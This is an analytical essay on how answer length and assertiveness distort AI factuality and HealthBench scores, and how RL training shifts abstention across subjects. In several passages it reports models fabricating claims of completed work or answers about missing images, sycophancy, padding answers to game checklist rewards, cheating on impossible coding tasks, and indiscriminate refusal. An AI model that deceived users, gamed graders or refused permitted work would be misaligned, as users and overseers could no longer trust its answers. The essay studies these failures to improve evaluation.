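The share of answers with a major error fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. This measure, like the all-or-nothing reward, favours short answers even when precision stays the same, because each additional claim adds another chance of error.

If errors are independent, each of o3's claims had about a 2.8% chance of containing a major error, since 22.0% of its answers had at least one and its answers averaged 8.8 claims. At that rate, 19.1% of answers with 7.5 claims would contain a major error, so shorter answers alone would account for about 3 points of the 17-percentage-point fall. For gpt-5-main, shorter answers alone would lower the share of answers with a major error from GPT-4o's 20.6% to about 17.5%, a third of the way to the actual 11.6%. Real errors cluster in some answers, so these figures are only a guide.

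The published share of o3's answers with at least one error is 22%, which counts only major errors. If minor errors were included and errors were independent, the share would be about 70%. Errors probably also cluster in some answers, which lowers the share of answers that contain any.

### The grader

The grader for the production prompts is a language model with web access. It extracts the claims from each answer, checks them for errors and classifies each error as major or minor. OpenAI had people independently judge some of the extracted claims, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

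That level of agreement is close to the 78% that Amatya and colleagues measured between two people, but it is hard to interpret because most claims are correct. If a person and a program each marked 10% of claims as wrong at random, they would agree on 82%. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the claims for this check. A sample with many doubtful claims would lower the agreement, and 75% would then be more impressive.

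Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates. A grader that misses half of every model's errors would leave the percentage reductions unchanged, and a grader that wrongly rejects a fixed share of correct claims would make the reductions look smaller than they are. Grading mistakes that favour one model are a more serious problem. For example, a model that is better at searching may repeat a false statement from a web page, and the grader may find the same page and accept the statement.

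### What OpenAI disclosed about training

OpenAI says reducing factual errors was one of its aims in training GPT-5. It trained the models to browse effectively and tried to reduce errors when they rely on memory, with particular attention to complex, open-ended questions. It does not describe a factuality reward or say whether the number of claims or the length of an answer affected any reward. It also gives no results from before and after a particular training stage.

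The card is more specific about two other behaviours. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, which is flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, and used the score as a reward signal to reduce it. To reduce false claims about completed work, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. In some, the browsing tool was broken, and in others the user asked about an image that wasn't there.

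| Share of responses graded deceptive | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

This is the clearest link between a disclosed reward and a less assertive GPT-5, although the test situations closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a successor released in December 2025, was at first more willing than earlier models to make up answers about missing images. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes this partly to prompts with strict format rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer, which the model followed instead of abstaining.

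OpenAI compared only finished models, as it did with o1 and o3, so it is unclear why claims per answer fell in the production figures. The cause may be factuality training or a general change in style. A shared change in style is plausible because gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking both lost about 1.3 claims, but OpenAI published no experiment that would test this. It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning was involved for gpt-5-main, because OpenAI names only the thinking models as trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

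### Error rates without a claim count

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI showed the number of correct claims only in the chart and discussed the two error rates in the text. Its descriptions of factuality tests in later cards also mention only error rates, and the tests keep changing.

OpenAI again used production prompts to test GPT-5.2 Thinking and found it on par with its predecessors or slightly better. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card lists error rates for the older GPT-5 Thinking of 1.1% for claims and 7.3% for answers. In August, OpenAI reported 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. The claim-level rate fell to about a quarter while the answer-level rate rose by about half, so OpenAI can't have measured the same thing both times. The prompts, graders or reasoning settings may have changed. OpenAI explains in a note to *Introducing GPT-5.2* that claim-level rates are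 far below answer-level rates because most answers contain many claims, which is a reason to publish the number of claims per answer.

The number of claims per answer also mattered for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The newsletter karozieminski, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that single claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but that the chance of any mistake in an answer improved by only 3%. It attributes the difference to more facts per answer. The 23% probably refers to a fall in the error rate, since a model that is already right more than 81% of the time can't be right 23% more often. If so, and if errors were spread among answers in the same way as before, GPT-5.5 made about a quarter more claims per answer than GPT-5.4. Users who need a whole answer to be correct would hardly notice the improvement in single claims.

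OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) introduced three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these sets don't reflect ordinary use. It now also counts answers with any factual error, not just a major one.

The Verge (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant produced "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes prompts. This could refer to the number of wrong claims or to their share of all claims. On a set of clinicians' questions, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 21% longer than its predecessor's. If the number of claims also rose by 21% on the high-stakes prompts, a 52.5% fall in the share of wrong claims would mean a fall of about 43% in their number.

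OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes only two measures, both on the user-flagged conversations: whether an answer contains any error, and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. For an updated version in August, OpenAI again used the three prompt sets and both error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

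Very different sets of answers can produce the same 60% fall in the share of claims that are wrong. In this invented example, the old model gets 10% of its claims wrong and the new one 4%. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Model | Claims | Right | Wrong | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 65% |
| New model, shorter answers | 5 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 18% |
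| New model, same number of claims | 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 34% |
| New model, longer answers | 25 | 24.0 | 1.0 | 64% |

The shorter answers leave out nearly half of the correct information, while the longer ones give the user much more of it but contain as many false statements as before. A reader can roughly estimate the number of claims from the two error rates, though the estimate will be too low if errors cluster.

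OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes only the answer-level rate, which isn't enough to do even that. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the user-flagged conversations, and that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. Choosing conversations in which earlier models failed may make new models look better than they are, since a new model that errs just as often overall will make some of its errors in other conversations.

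Length is a particular concern for GPT-6 Sol, whose answers on OpenAI's main health test were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If 40% of a model's answers contain an error and the model then makes 45% fewer claims with the same precision, the share of answers with an error falls to about 24%, assuming errors are independent. A reader who sees only the answer-level rate can't distinguish this drop from a real gain in accuracy.

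## HealthBench and the reward for longer answers

Scoring models by the share of their answers that contain an error favours models that say less. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, has the opposite bias because it scores each answer against a checklist, and answers that say more usually satisfy more of the items.

### How a checklist becomes a score

In HealthBench, the model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Positive points reward helpful content, such as advice on when to see a doctor, and negative points penalise errors. A language model decides which criteria the reply meets.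 The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose the checklist for a question about a sprained ankle has ten criteria worth 5 points each, and one worth −5 for advising the user to run on it. An answer that meets six of the positive criteria gets 30 of 50 points, or 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding a sentence about wrapping the ankle could meet a seventh criterion and raise the score to 70. Adding a false sentence about how common sprains are would instead leave the score at 60, because no criterion covers it.

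More generally, suppose a statement has probability p of meeting a criterion worth w points and probability q of meeting one that deducts v points. If the positive points add up to P, including the statement changes the expected score by

(pw − qv)/P.

Adding a statement raises the answer's expected score when pw is greater than qv, where p is the chance that the statement earns w points and q is the chance that it loses v points. A checklist can name only a few of the possible errors, so q is close to zero for most statements. Even a small chance of earning points then makes a statement worth including.

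Some checklists have a general criterion against false information, but it carries little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of HealthBench's criteria. About 76% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 22.5% goes to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Criteria that require the judge to check whether statements are true make up 7.8%. HealthBench is still better balanced than the checklists Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, which gave about 90% of their weight to rewarding content.

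OpenAI also reports three related tests. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 of the most difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that physicians agreed on. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER.

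### OpenAI's length adjustment

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria that earn points. It adds that developers can use long answers to "artificially increase scores" without making a model safer or more useful. OpenAI therefore publishes scores adjusted for length. An answer of 2,000 characters, a little over 300 words, keeps its original score. OpenAI deducts points for each additional 500 characters and adds the same number for each 500 below 2,000.

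| Test | Points per 500 characters | Deduction at 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

On HealthBench Professional, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.6 with answers that averaged 2,894 characters. That is 894 characters over the 2,000-character limit, so the deduction is 894/500 × 1.47, or 2.6 points, and the adjusted score is 54.0. On HealthBench, it scored 52.1 with answers that averaged 1,514 characters. That is 486 characters under the limit, so the bonus is 486/500 × 2.99, or 2.9 points, and the adjusted score is 55.0.

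The length adjustment can account for most of a reported improvement. Sol's adjusted HealthBench score was 3.6 points above that of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. Its raw score was 1.2 points higher, and the other 2.4 points came from the adjustment, because Sol wrote shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, where Sol's answers were longer, it gained about 16 points with or without the adjustment, so length doesn't explain that gain.

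In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave both scores for eight models. These are five of them on HealthBench.

| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the eight and the lowest adjusted score. But long answers don't guarantee a high raw score. On Professional, GPT-5.1 again wrote the longest answers but had the lowest score even before the adjustment.

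The deduction is also too small for most extra statements to lower the expected score. HealthBench deducts about 0.6 points for a sentence of 100 characters. In the ankle example, each criterion is worth 10 points on the 100-point scale, so adding the sentence raises the expected score if it has more than a 6% chance of meeting a criterion. At the HealthBench Hard rate, the chance would have to be above 8%.

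OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts, so the adjusted score measures how much a model writes by default, not how well it could follow an instruction to be brief.

### What a straight line misses

OpenAI estimated the rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much the score rose with length. This design is sensible because a model has the same knowledge at every setting. Comparing different models would confuse the effect of length with the effect of medical knowledge.

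Answers of the same length can make very different numbers of claims. A paragraph of drug doses may contain ten checkable claims, while a paragraph of reassurance and general advice may contain none. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical checklists, it improved most on the criteria for safety disclaimers, where the share it satisfied rose from 26% to 60%. A line telling the user to consult a doctor makes an answer longer but adds no factual claim. Conversely, a model that makes more claims in fewer characters gets a bonus, even if the extra claims are false.

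The relation between length and score can't be linear throughout, because a checklist has a limited number of points. The first few sentences of an answer should earn most of them, and later sentences progressively fewer. A linear adjustment therefore compensates very short answers too little and penalizes very long ones too much. HealthBench Consensus probably shows this effect. OpenAI's recent models score about 95 on it, so a longer answer can gain almost nothing, and the rate is only 0.20.

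The line also gives odd results at the extremes. Unless OpenAI limits the bonus, a blank reply would score 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score was 17.8.

Variation in length makes no difference to the adjustment either. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares medical models, explains that Professional adjusts each of a model's 4,200 grades before averaging them. Because the adjustment is linear, this gives the same result as adjusting the average once. A model that alternates between 1,000 and 5,000 characters loses as many points as one that always writes 3,000, although users would experience them very differently.

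A rate estimated from OpenAI's models may not suit other companies' models. If another model lengthens its answers with repetition, its score rises by less per 500 characters than the estimated rate, so the adjustment deducts more than the model gained from length. Estimating the rate separately for each model would solve this but requires running every model at several lengths.

#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

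AlpacaEval uses a different correction, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. They fit a statistical model to the judging model's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and then calculate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. They estimate the effect of length separately for each tested model and let it level off when the difference is large, which avoids two of the weaknesses of OpenAI's line.

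*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that the correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with the LMSYS Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained on human preferences lost the most from the correction. A similar check for HealthBench would compare the adjusted scores with physicians' overall preferences between answers.

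Statistical corrections for length work poorly when two models rarely write answers of similar length. DatologyAI tried to compare one of its small image-and-text models with a model from Alibaba at equal length, but their ranges of length overlapped by only 2.2%. Any adjusted comparison would have relied on guesses about answers that neither model writes.

### Length and confidence in preference training

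Rewards can favour long answers as easily as tests can. In 2024, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model, which predicts people's choices between answers, with a reward for length alone. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that this change reproduced most of the improvement that preference training had brought over imitation. The reward models had learned a bias towards length from the human choices in their training data.

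Huang and colleagues showed in the same year that developers can correct some of this bias towards longer answers. Removing the part of the reward due to length raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test of whether they pick the better answer. GPT-4 also favoured longer answers as a judge, so replacing human judges with a language model doesn't remove the bias.

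These results measure length but don't show how many of the added sentences were claims or whether they were true. They also predate most of today's reasoning models. Since then, many researchers have replaced the single preference score with written checklists, partly because a checklist shows what the reward is for. The 2026 experiments show that answers can still get longer quickly when they are scored with a checklist.

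Preference training can also favour confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models preferred high confidence regardless of the answer's quality. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that people who compare answers for preference datasets tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. A model trained on such choices can learn to drop "probably" without making more claims.

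A checklist can also push a model toward more cautious wording. *KMed-31B Technical Report* reports HealthBench Hard scores before and after NAVER's medical training. The score rose from 25.1 to 50.1 on conversations that test hedging, and from 22.9 to 47.3 on those that test whether the model asks for missing information. Checklists were only part of that training. NAVER's example answers also stated their assumptions and asked about missing details, so imitation probably contributed. The scores don't show whether the model became better at judging when it was likely to be wrong.

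### Training on the checklist itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested checkpoints of their checklist-trained medical model on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria they had not used in training. The last column below applies OpenAI's rate to their results.

| Checkpoint | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,067 | 21.2 | 20.8 |
| 125 | 2,859 | 27.5 | 22.4 |
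| 225 | 3,126 | 29.3 | 22.6 |
| 375 | 3,400 | 31.4 | 23.0 |
| End | 3,444 | 30.8 | 22.2 |

The raw score rose by 9.6 points and the length-adjusted score by 1.4. The model gained about 3.5 raw points per extra 500 characters, not much more than the 2.99 that OpenAI's models gain from a higher verbosity setting. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from longer answers, although OpenAI's rate may not apply to a small Qwen model.

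Total claims and incorrect claims both rose on HealthBench, as they had on the team's own medical questions, and the share of incorrect claims did not generally fall. Judges who saw no checklist rated the final answers higher than the original ones for completeness (5.44 against 4.60 out of 7) but lower for factual correctness (4.36 against 4.78). Mahmoud and colleagues publish the claim counts only as curves, so readers can't calculate what share of the added claims were correct. The other checklist studies from 2026 described here report length or quality scores but no claim counts or factual precision.

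A lenient judge makes answers grow even longer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with rewards from GPT-4o-mini and from a more reliable judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to give credit for mentioning the right topic when the criterion required a specific claim, which can reward a model for covering many topics vaguely.

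#### Adding up points or giving one rating

NAVER's team found that how a judge combines the criteria affects answer length. They trained a model with checklists in two ways. In the first, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the points. In the second, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer one overall rating. The table shows the results after 200 training steps.

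| Measure | Points added up | One overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria met during training | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| Professional, raw | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| Professional, adjusted | 44.6 | 53.5 |

Rewarding the sum of the points made the final answers about twice as long. *KMed-31B Technical Report* suggests that an overall rating stops rising once more details no longer change the judge's opinion, whereas a sum keeps rising with every item on the list that the answer covers. NAVER chose the overall rating for this stage of training.

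The adjusted score of 3.8 exaggerates the harm, because OpenAI's linear length adjustment is a poor guide for answers this long. If NAVER used OpenAI's rates, answers on HealthBench Hard averaged about 8,700 characters from the model rewarded by adding up points and 4,400 from the model rewarded with an overall rating. The additional 4,300 characters added 5.7 raw points, or about 0.7 per 500 characters, while the adjustment deducted 3.92 per 500. The same calculation for HealthBench Professional gives a gain of about 0.5 points per 500 characters and a deduction of 1.47. The models differed in their rewards as well as their answer lengths, but the result fits the expectation that extra text adds fewer and fewer points as answers get longer.

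#### When shorter answers don't help

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that length is a symptom of a deeper fault in scoring answers by adding up points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and its answers became four times as long. But its score on the physician-consensus criteria, which measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

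To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, which is no more than the change from a simple paraphrase. A model can therefore gain reward by omitting important advice and listing several unimportant items.

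Making the trained model's answers 42% shorter did not change the consensus score. Grouping related criteria, so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss without rewording any of them. The researchers' full method also cancels a group's points if the answer makes a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the HealthBench score to 35.0 and the consensus score to 36.8, which was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

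A length penalty can still keep responses from growing uncontrollably. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Its responses stayed a steady length throughout training when it was trained with both a checklist reward and a length penalty. Without the penalty, the responses grew until training became unstable, and with ordinary GRPO they shrank to almost nothing.

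## Whether the habit carries over from one subject to another

Training on medical checklists makes a model write longer medical answers, but it may not make it say more about history. This matters because developers do much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, while people ask chatbots about many other subjects.

One interpretation of the evidence is that training changes how readily a model makes claims in general. If so, a model that learns to guess in algebra should also guess more often about birthdays, even if its training included no questions about them.

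Training may instead teach separate habits for different kinds of question. Rewarding guesses in algebra would then change how the model handles algebra and perhaps similar problems in physics, but how often it attempts questions about birthdays should stay the same or change in no consistent direction.

It is also possible that training changes only a model's knowledge and answer format, and that assertiveness only appears to carry over to other subjects. The model may attempt more questions because it knows more answers, or because it has learned a format with no place for "I don't know". If so, the effect on other subjects should disappear when testers hold knowledge fixed and accept any form of abstention.

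A general increase in willingness to answer can produce uneven results across subjects. Suppose a model answers whenever it is more than 50% confident, and training lowers that threshold to 20% for every subject. Its attempt rate then rises by the share of questions on which its confidence is between 20% and 50%. If that share is 5% in geography and 40% for minor politicians, the attempt rate rises by 5 points in the first and 40 in the second, although the threshold fell equally in both. A fair comparison would use questions on which the model is equally confident. The main experiments don't do this, so they are better evidence of the direction of a change than of its size.

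### Training on mathematics, testing on facts

The most direct test is in Shi, Zhao and Song's *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then asked them questions that have no answer. Every question came with an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know. In the standard version of the training, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so the models were allowed to abstain but were never rewarded for it.

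Two of the tests were mathematical. UMWP contains simple word problems that can't be solved, and the team's own test, SUM, contains competition problems with missing or contradictory information. The third, SelfAware, has 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

After training, all four models abstained less on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 30% to 8% on UMWP. Shi and colleagues report that abstention could fall by more than 80%, but that is relative to a low starting rate. Before training, the models averaged between 0% and 20% across the tests.

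The fall on SelfAware is the important result because the training contained only mathematics. Better knowledge can't explain it, since nobody knows the answers to these questions, but the answer format might. The program counted an abstention only if the exact words "I don't know" appeared in the answer box, so a reply that explained why a question had no answer but left out that phrase counted as a failure to abstain. A model that has earned rewards by putting numbers and formulas in the box may also put something there whatever the question is.

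### Restoring abstention with unanswerable problems

Shi and colleagues then replaced some of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini made the changes, usually by removing a condition or making it vague. One problem originally said that a list of consecutive whole numbers began with 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible. A model with the standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained with unanswerable problems identified the missing information and abstained.

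The table compares standard training with a version in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The first figure in each cell is for standard training.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP (mathematics) | Abstention, SelfAware (facts) | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
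| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Training with a small share of unanswerable math problems led three of the four models to abstain often on factual questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. All the factual questions in the experiment were unanswerable, and the answerable tests covered mathematics and some physics. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware. Abstention can spread indiscriminately. In the TruthRL experiments, the R-Tuning model declined most school mathematics problems after training on factual questions. Asking Shi and colleagues' models some easy factual questions would show whether they had learned to recognize the ones they can't answer or only to say "I don't know" by default.

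#### How much unanswerable material it takes

The reward explains part of the change. Suppose a share m of the problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which ones. Abstaining gives an average reward of m, and answering gives (1 − m)p, where p is the model's chance of solving an answerable problem. Abstaining therefore has the higher average reward when p is below m/(1 − m). The table shows this threshold alongside approximate abstention rates, averaged over the three unanswerable tests.

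| Unanswerable share | Break-even confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | under 20% | about 15% |
| 1% | 1% | under 20% | about 15% |
| 10% | 11% | 80% | about 15% |
| 30% | 43% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

When half the problems are unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell them from the answerable ones would do best by abstaining on everything. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell only from about 55% to 45%, so it had clearly learned to tell many of them apart within mathematics. Llama's accuracy fell more, from about 36% to 25%.

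Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely responded to the 10% mixture, probably because it almost never abstained on mathematics before training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the sampled answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simplified setting, where a trait that correlates with reward can't become more or less common if no answer displays it. With 30% unanswerable problems, the model had more chances to abstain by luck and be rewarded for it.

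Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and judged 87% of o3-mini's changes to the problems correct. Training may therefore have sometimes rewarded abstaining on problems that were still solvable, which could account for part of the lost accuracy.

### A wider test of abstention

A set of only mathematical and factual questions can't show how far a change extends. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. They sorted the questions into six kinds:

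- questions with no known answer
- questions that rest on a false premise
- questions about events too recent for the model to know
- questions that depend on personal views
- questions that lack a necessary fact
- questions whose intent is unclear

One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

A reply counts as an abstention if it gives no definite answer, including when it asks for the missing weight. This avoids the problem with the answer box. A small Llama model classifies the replies, and it was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

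In the best-known result, abstention fell by an average of 24% in two reasoning models, compared with the chat models they were built from. The two were s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen 2.5, and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The drop extended to mathematics and science questions with missing information, even though the models had trained on those subjects. They often invented the missing detail.

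But developers trained both reasoning models to imitate worked examples, without a reward. The 24% drop is therefore evidence about learning to write long reasoning. It is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the models that produced the examples were trained with it.

The Tülu 3 models isolate the reward stage much better, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. A Llama base model went through imitation, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention generally improved during the first two stages and became worse during reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results with a model about nine times as large. The test questions also cover medicine, geography and moral dilemmas, so rewards for correct mathematics and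 for following formatting instructions seem to have affected behaviour well outside those tasks.

#### Differences between kinds of question

The earlier Tülu stages are harder to explain by a single general tendency to answer or abstain. Imitation raised abstention on most kinds of question but sharply lowered it on questions that lacked a necessary fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained few questions of that kind. If so, the model learned from particular examples when to abstain and didn't apply the lesson to questions like the one that left out the dog's weight.

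Finished models are just as uneven across subjects. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. OpenAI's o1 abstained more appropriately than GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but not in general. Models that were more accurate on school mathematics also tended to abstain more when a problem lacked information, but on questions about recent events, the more accurate models abstained less.

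Some of this variation reflects skill more than willingness to abstain. To abstain on a false premise, a model has to notice that the premise is false, and a model that misses it may still be willing to abstain on other questions. The test also has few questions like those in SimpleQA, which have a settled answer that the model doesn't know. Noticing that a question omits the dog's weight is different from noticing that one doesn't remember a date. The questions about recent events come closest to the second case.

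### Doubt in the reasoning and certainty in the answer

When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. The models often voiced doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. This weakens the idea that training removed the knowledge a model needs for abstaining, because that information is often still there but not reflected in the final answer.

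Kirichenko and colleagues also added a system prompt that described when to abstain, which raised abstention in both chat and reasoning models without significantly increasing unnecessary abstentions. They see the prompt as a practical aid that doesn't fix a deeper inability to reason about uncertainty. But the result, together with the doubts in the models' reasoning, is at least as consistent with reluctance to abstain as with that inability.

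The length of a model's reasoning also affects how often it abstains. The researchers stopped s1.1's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens and then made it answer. With more reasoning, the model was more accurate, but it abstained about as often on one mathematics test and less often on another. The model was the same each time, so training can't explain the difference. A reasoning model may thus look more assertive partly because it has written more before answering. Varying o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

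### OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits

Other research shows more clearly that using reinforcement learning to teach a trait in one subject can change behaviour in another. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model at OpenAI on 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and planning for risks. A language model wrote conversations that tested each trait under pressure in 12 domains, including health, law, education, mathematics and creative writing. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

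These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was a standard mixture for reinforcement learning. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mixture. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, Jagadeesh and colleagues found 30 significant gains and 3 significant losses.

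A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health and mental health tests, by about as much as the full version. Another model, whose trait conversations were all about health, did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations in other fields. On a test of whether models avoid cheating when a coding task is impossible, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

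The reward seems to have caused the spread. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations with the original reward, but on none when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead.

#### What the study says about assertiveness

Two of the traits concern honesty about uncertainty. "Truthfulness" means making the strongest claim that the evidence supports, and no stronger, while "metacognitive transparency" means showing one's assumptions and doubts. On new conversations, the truthfulness score rose from 0.37 to 0.54 and the transparency score from 0.32 to 0.47. The training directly targeted both traits, and neither score measures the number of claims. Jagadeesh and colleagues used part of AbstentionBench to study how scores vary across 13 OpenAI models, but they don't report a separate AbstentionBench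 result for the trait-trained model.

In one of the study's examples, a user whose eyes itch every spring demands a definite diagnosis. The comparison model says it is classic hay fever. The trait-trained model says that hay fever fits best, adds that it can't be certain online, and explains why an infection is less likely. The second answer is worded less confidently but makes at least as many claims as the first.

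The refusal rates are closer to a measure of assertiveness. They rose on 19 of the 20 evaluations with published rates, including from 0.7% to 8.5% on medical questions. In everyday conversations, they rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. These figures mix refusals of harmful requests with admissions of ignorance, so they show that general caution spread but don't show that the model became better at recognising what it doesn't know. The truthfulness score rose by about the same amount on conversations that neither model refused, so the gains in honesty don't depend on the refusals.

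The study is therefore good evidence that a trained trait can spread across subjects, but it doesn't establish that claim volume or attempt rate spreads in the same way. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the core experiment with open models and training data in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, including improvement in domains left out of training, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for these models and that newer models had less room to improve.

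### Why varied training could favour guessing

A theory of which traits spread would help predict whether guessing is one of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of training task, each with its own reward). One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and supply it.

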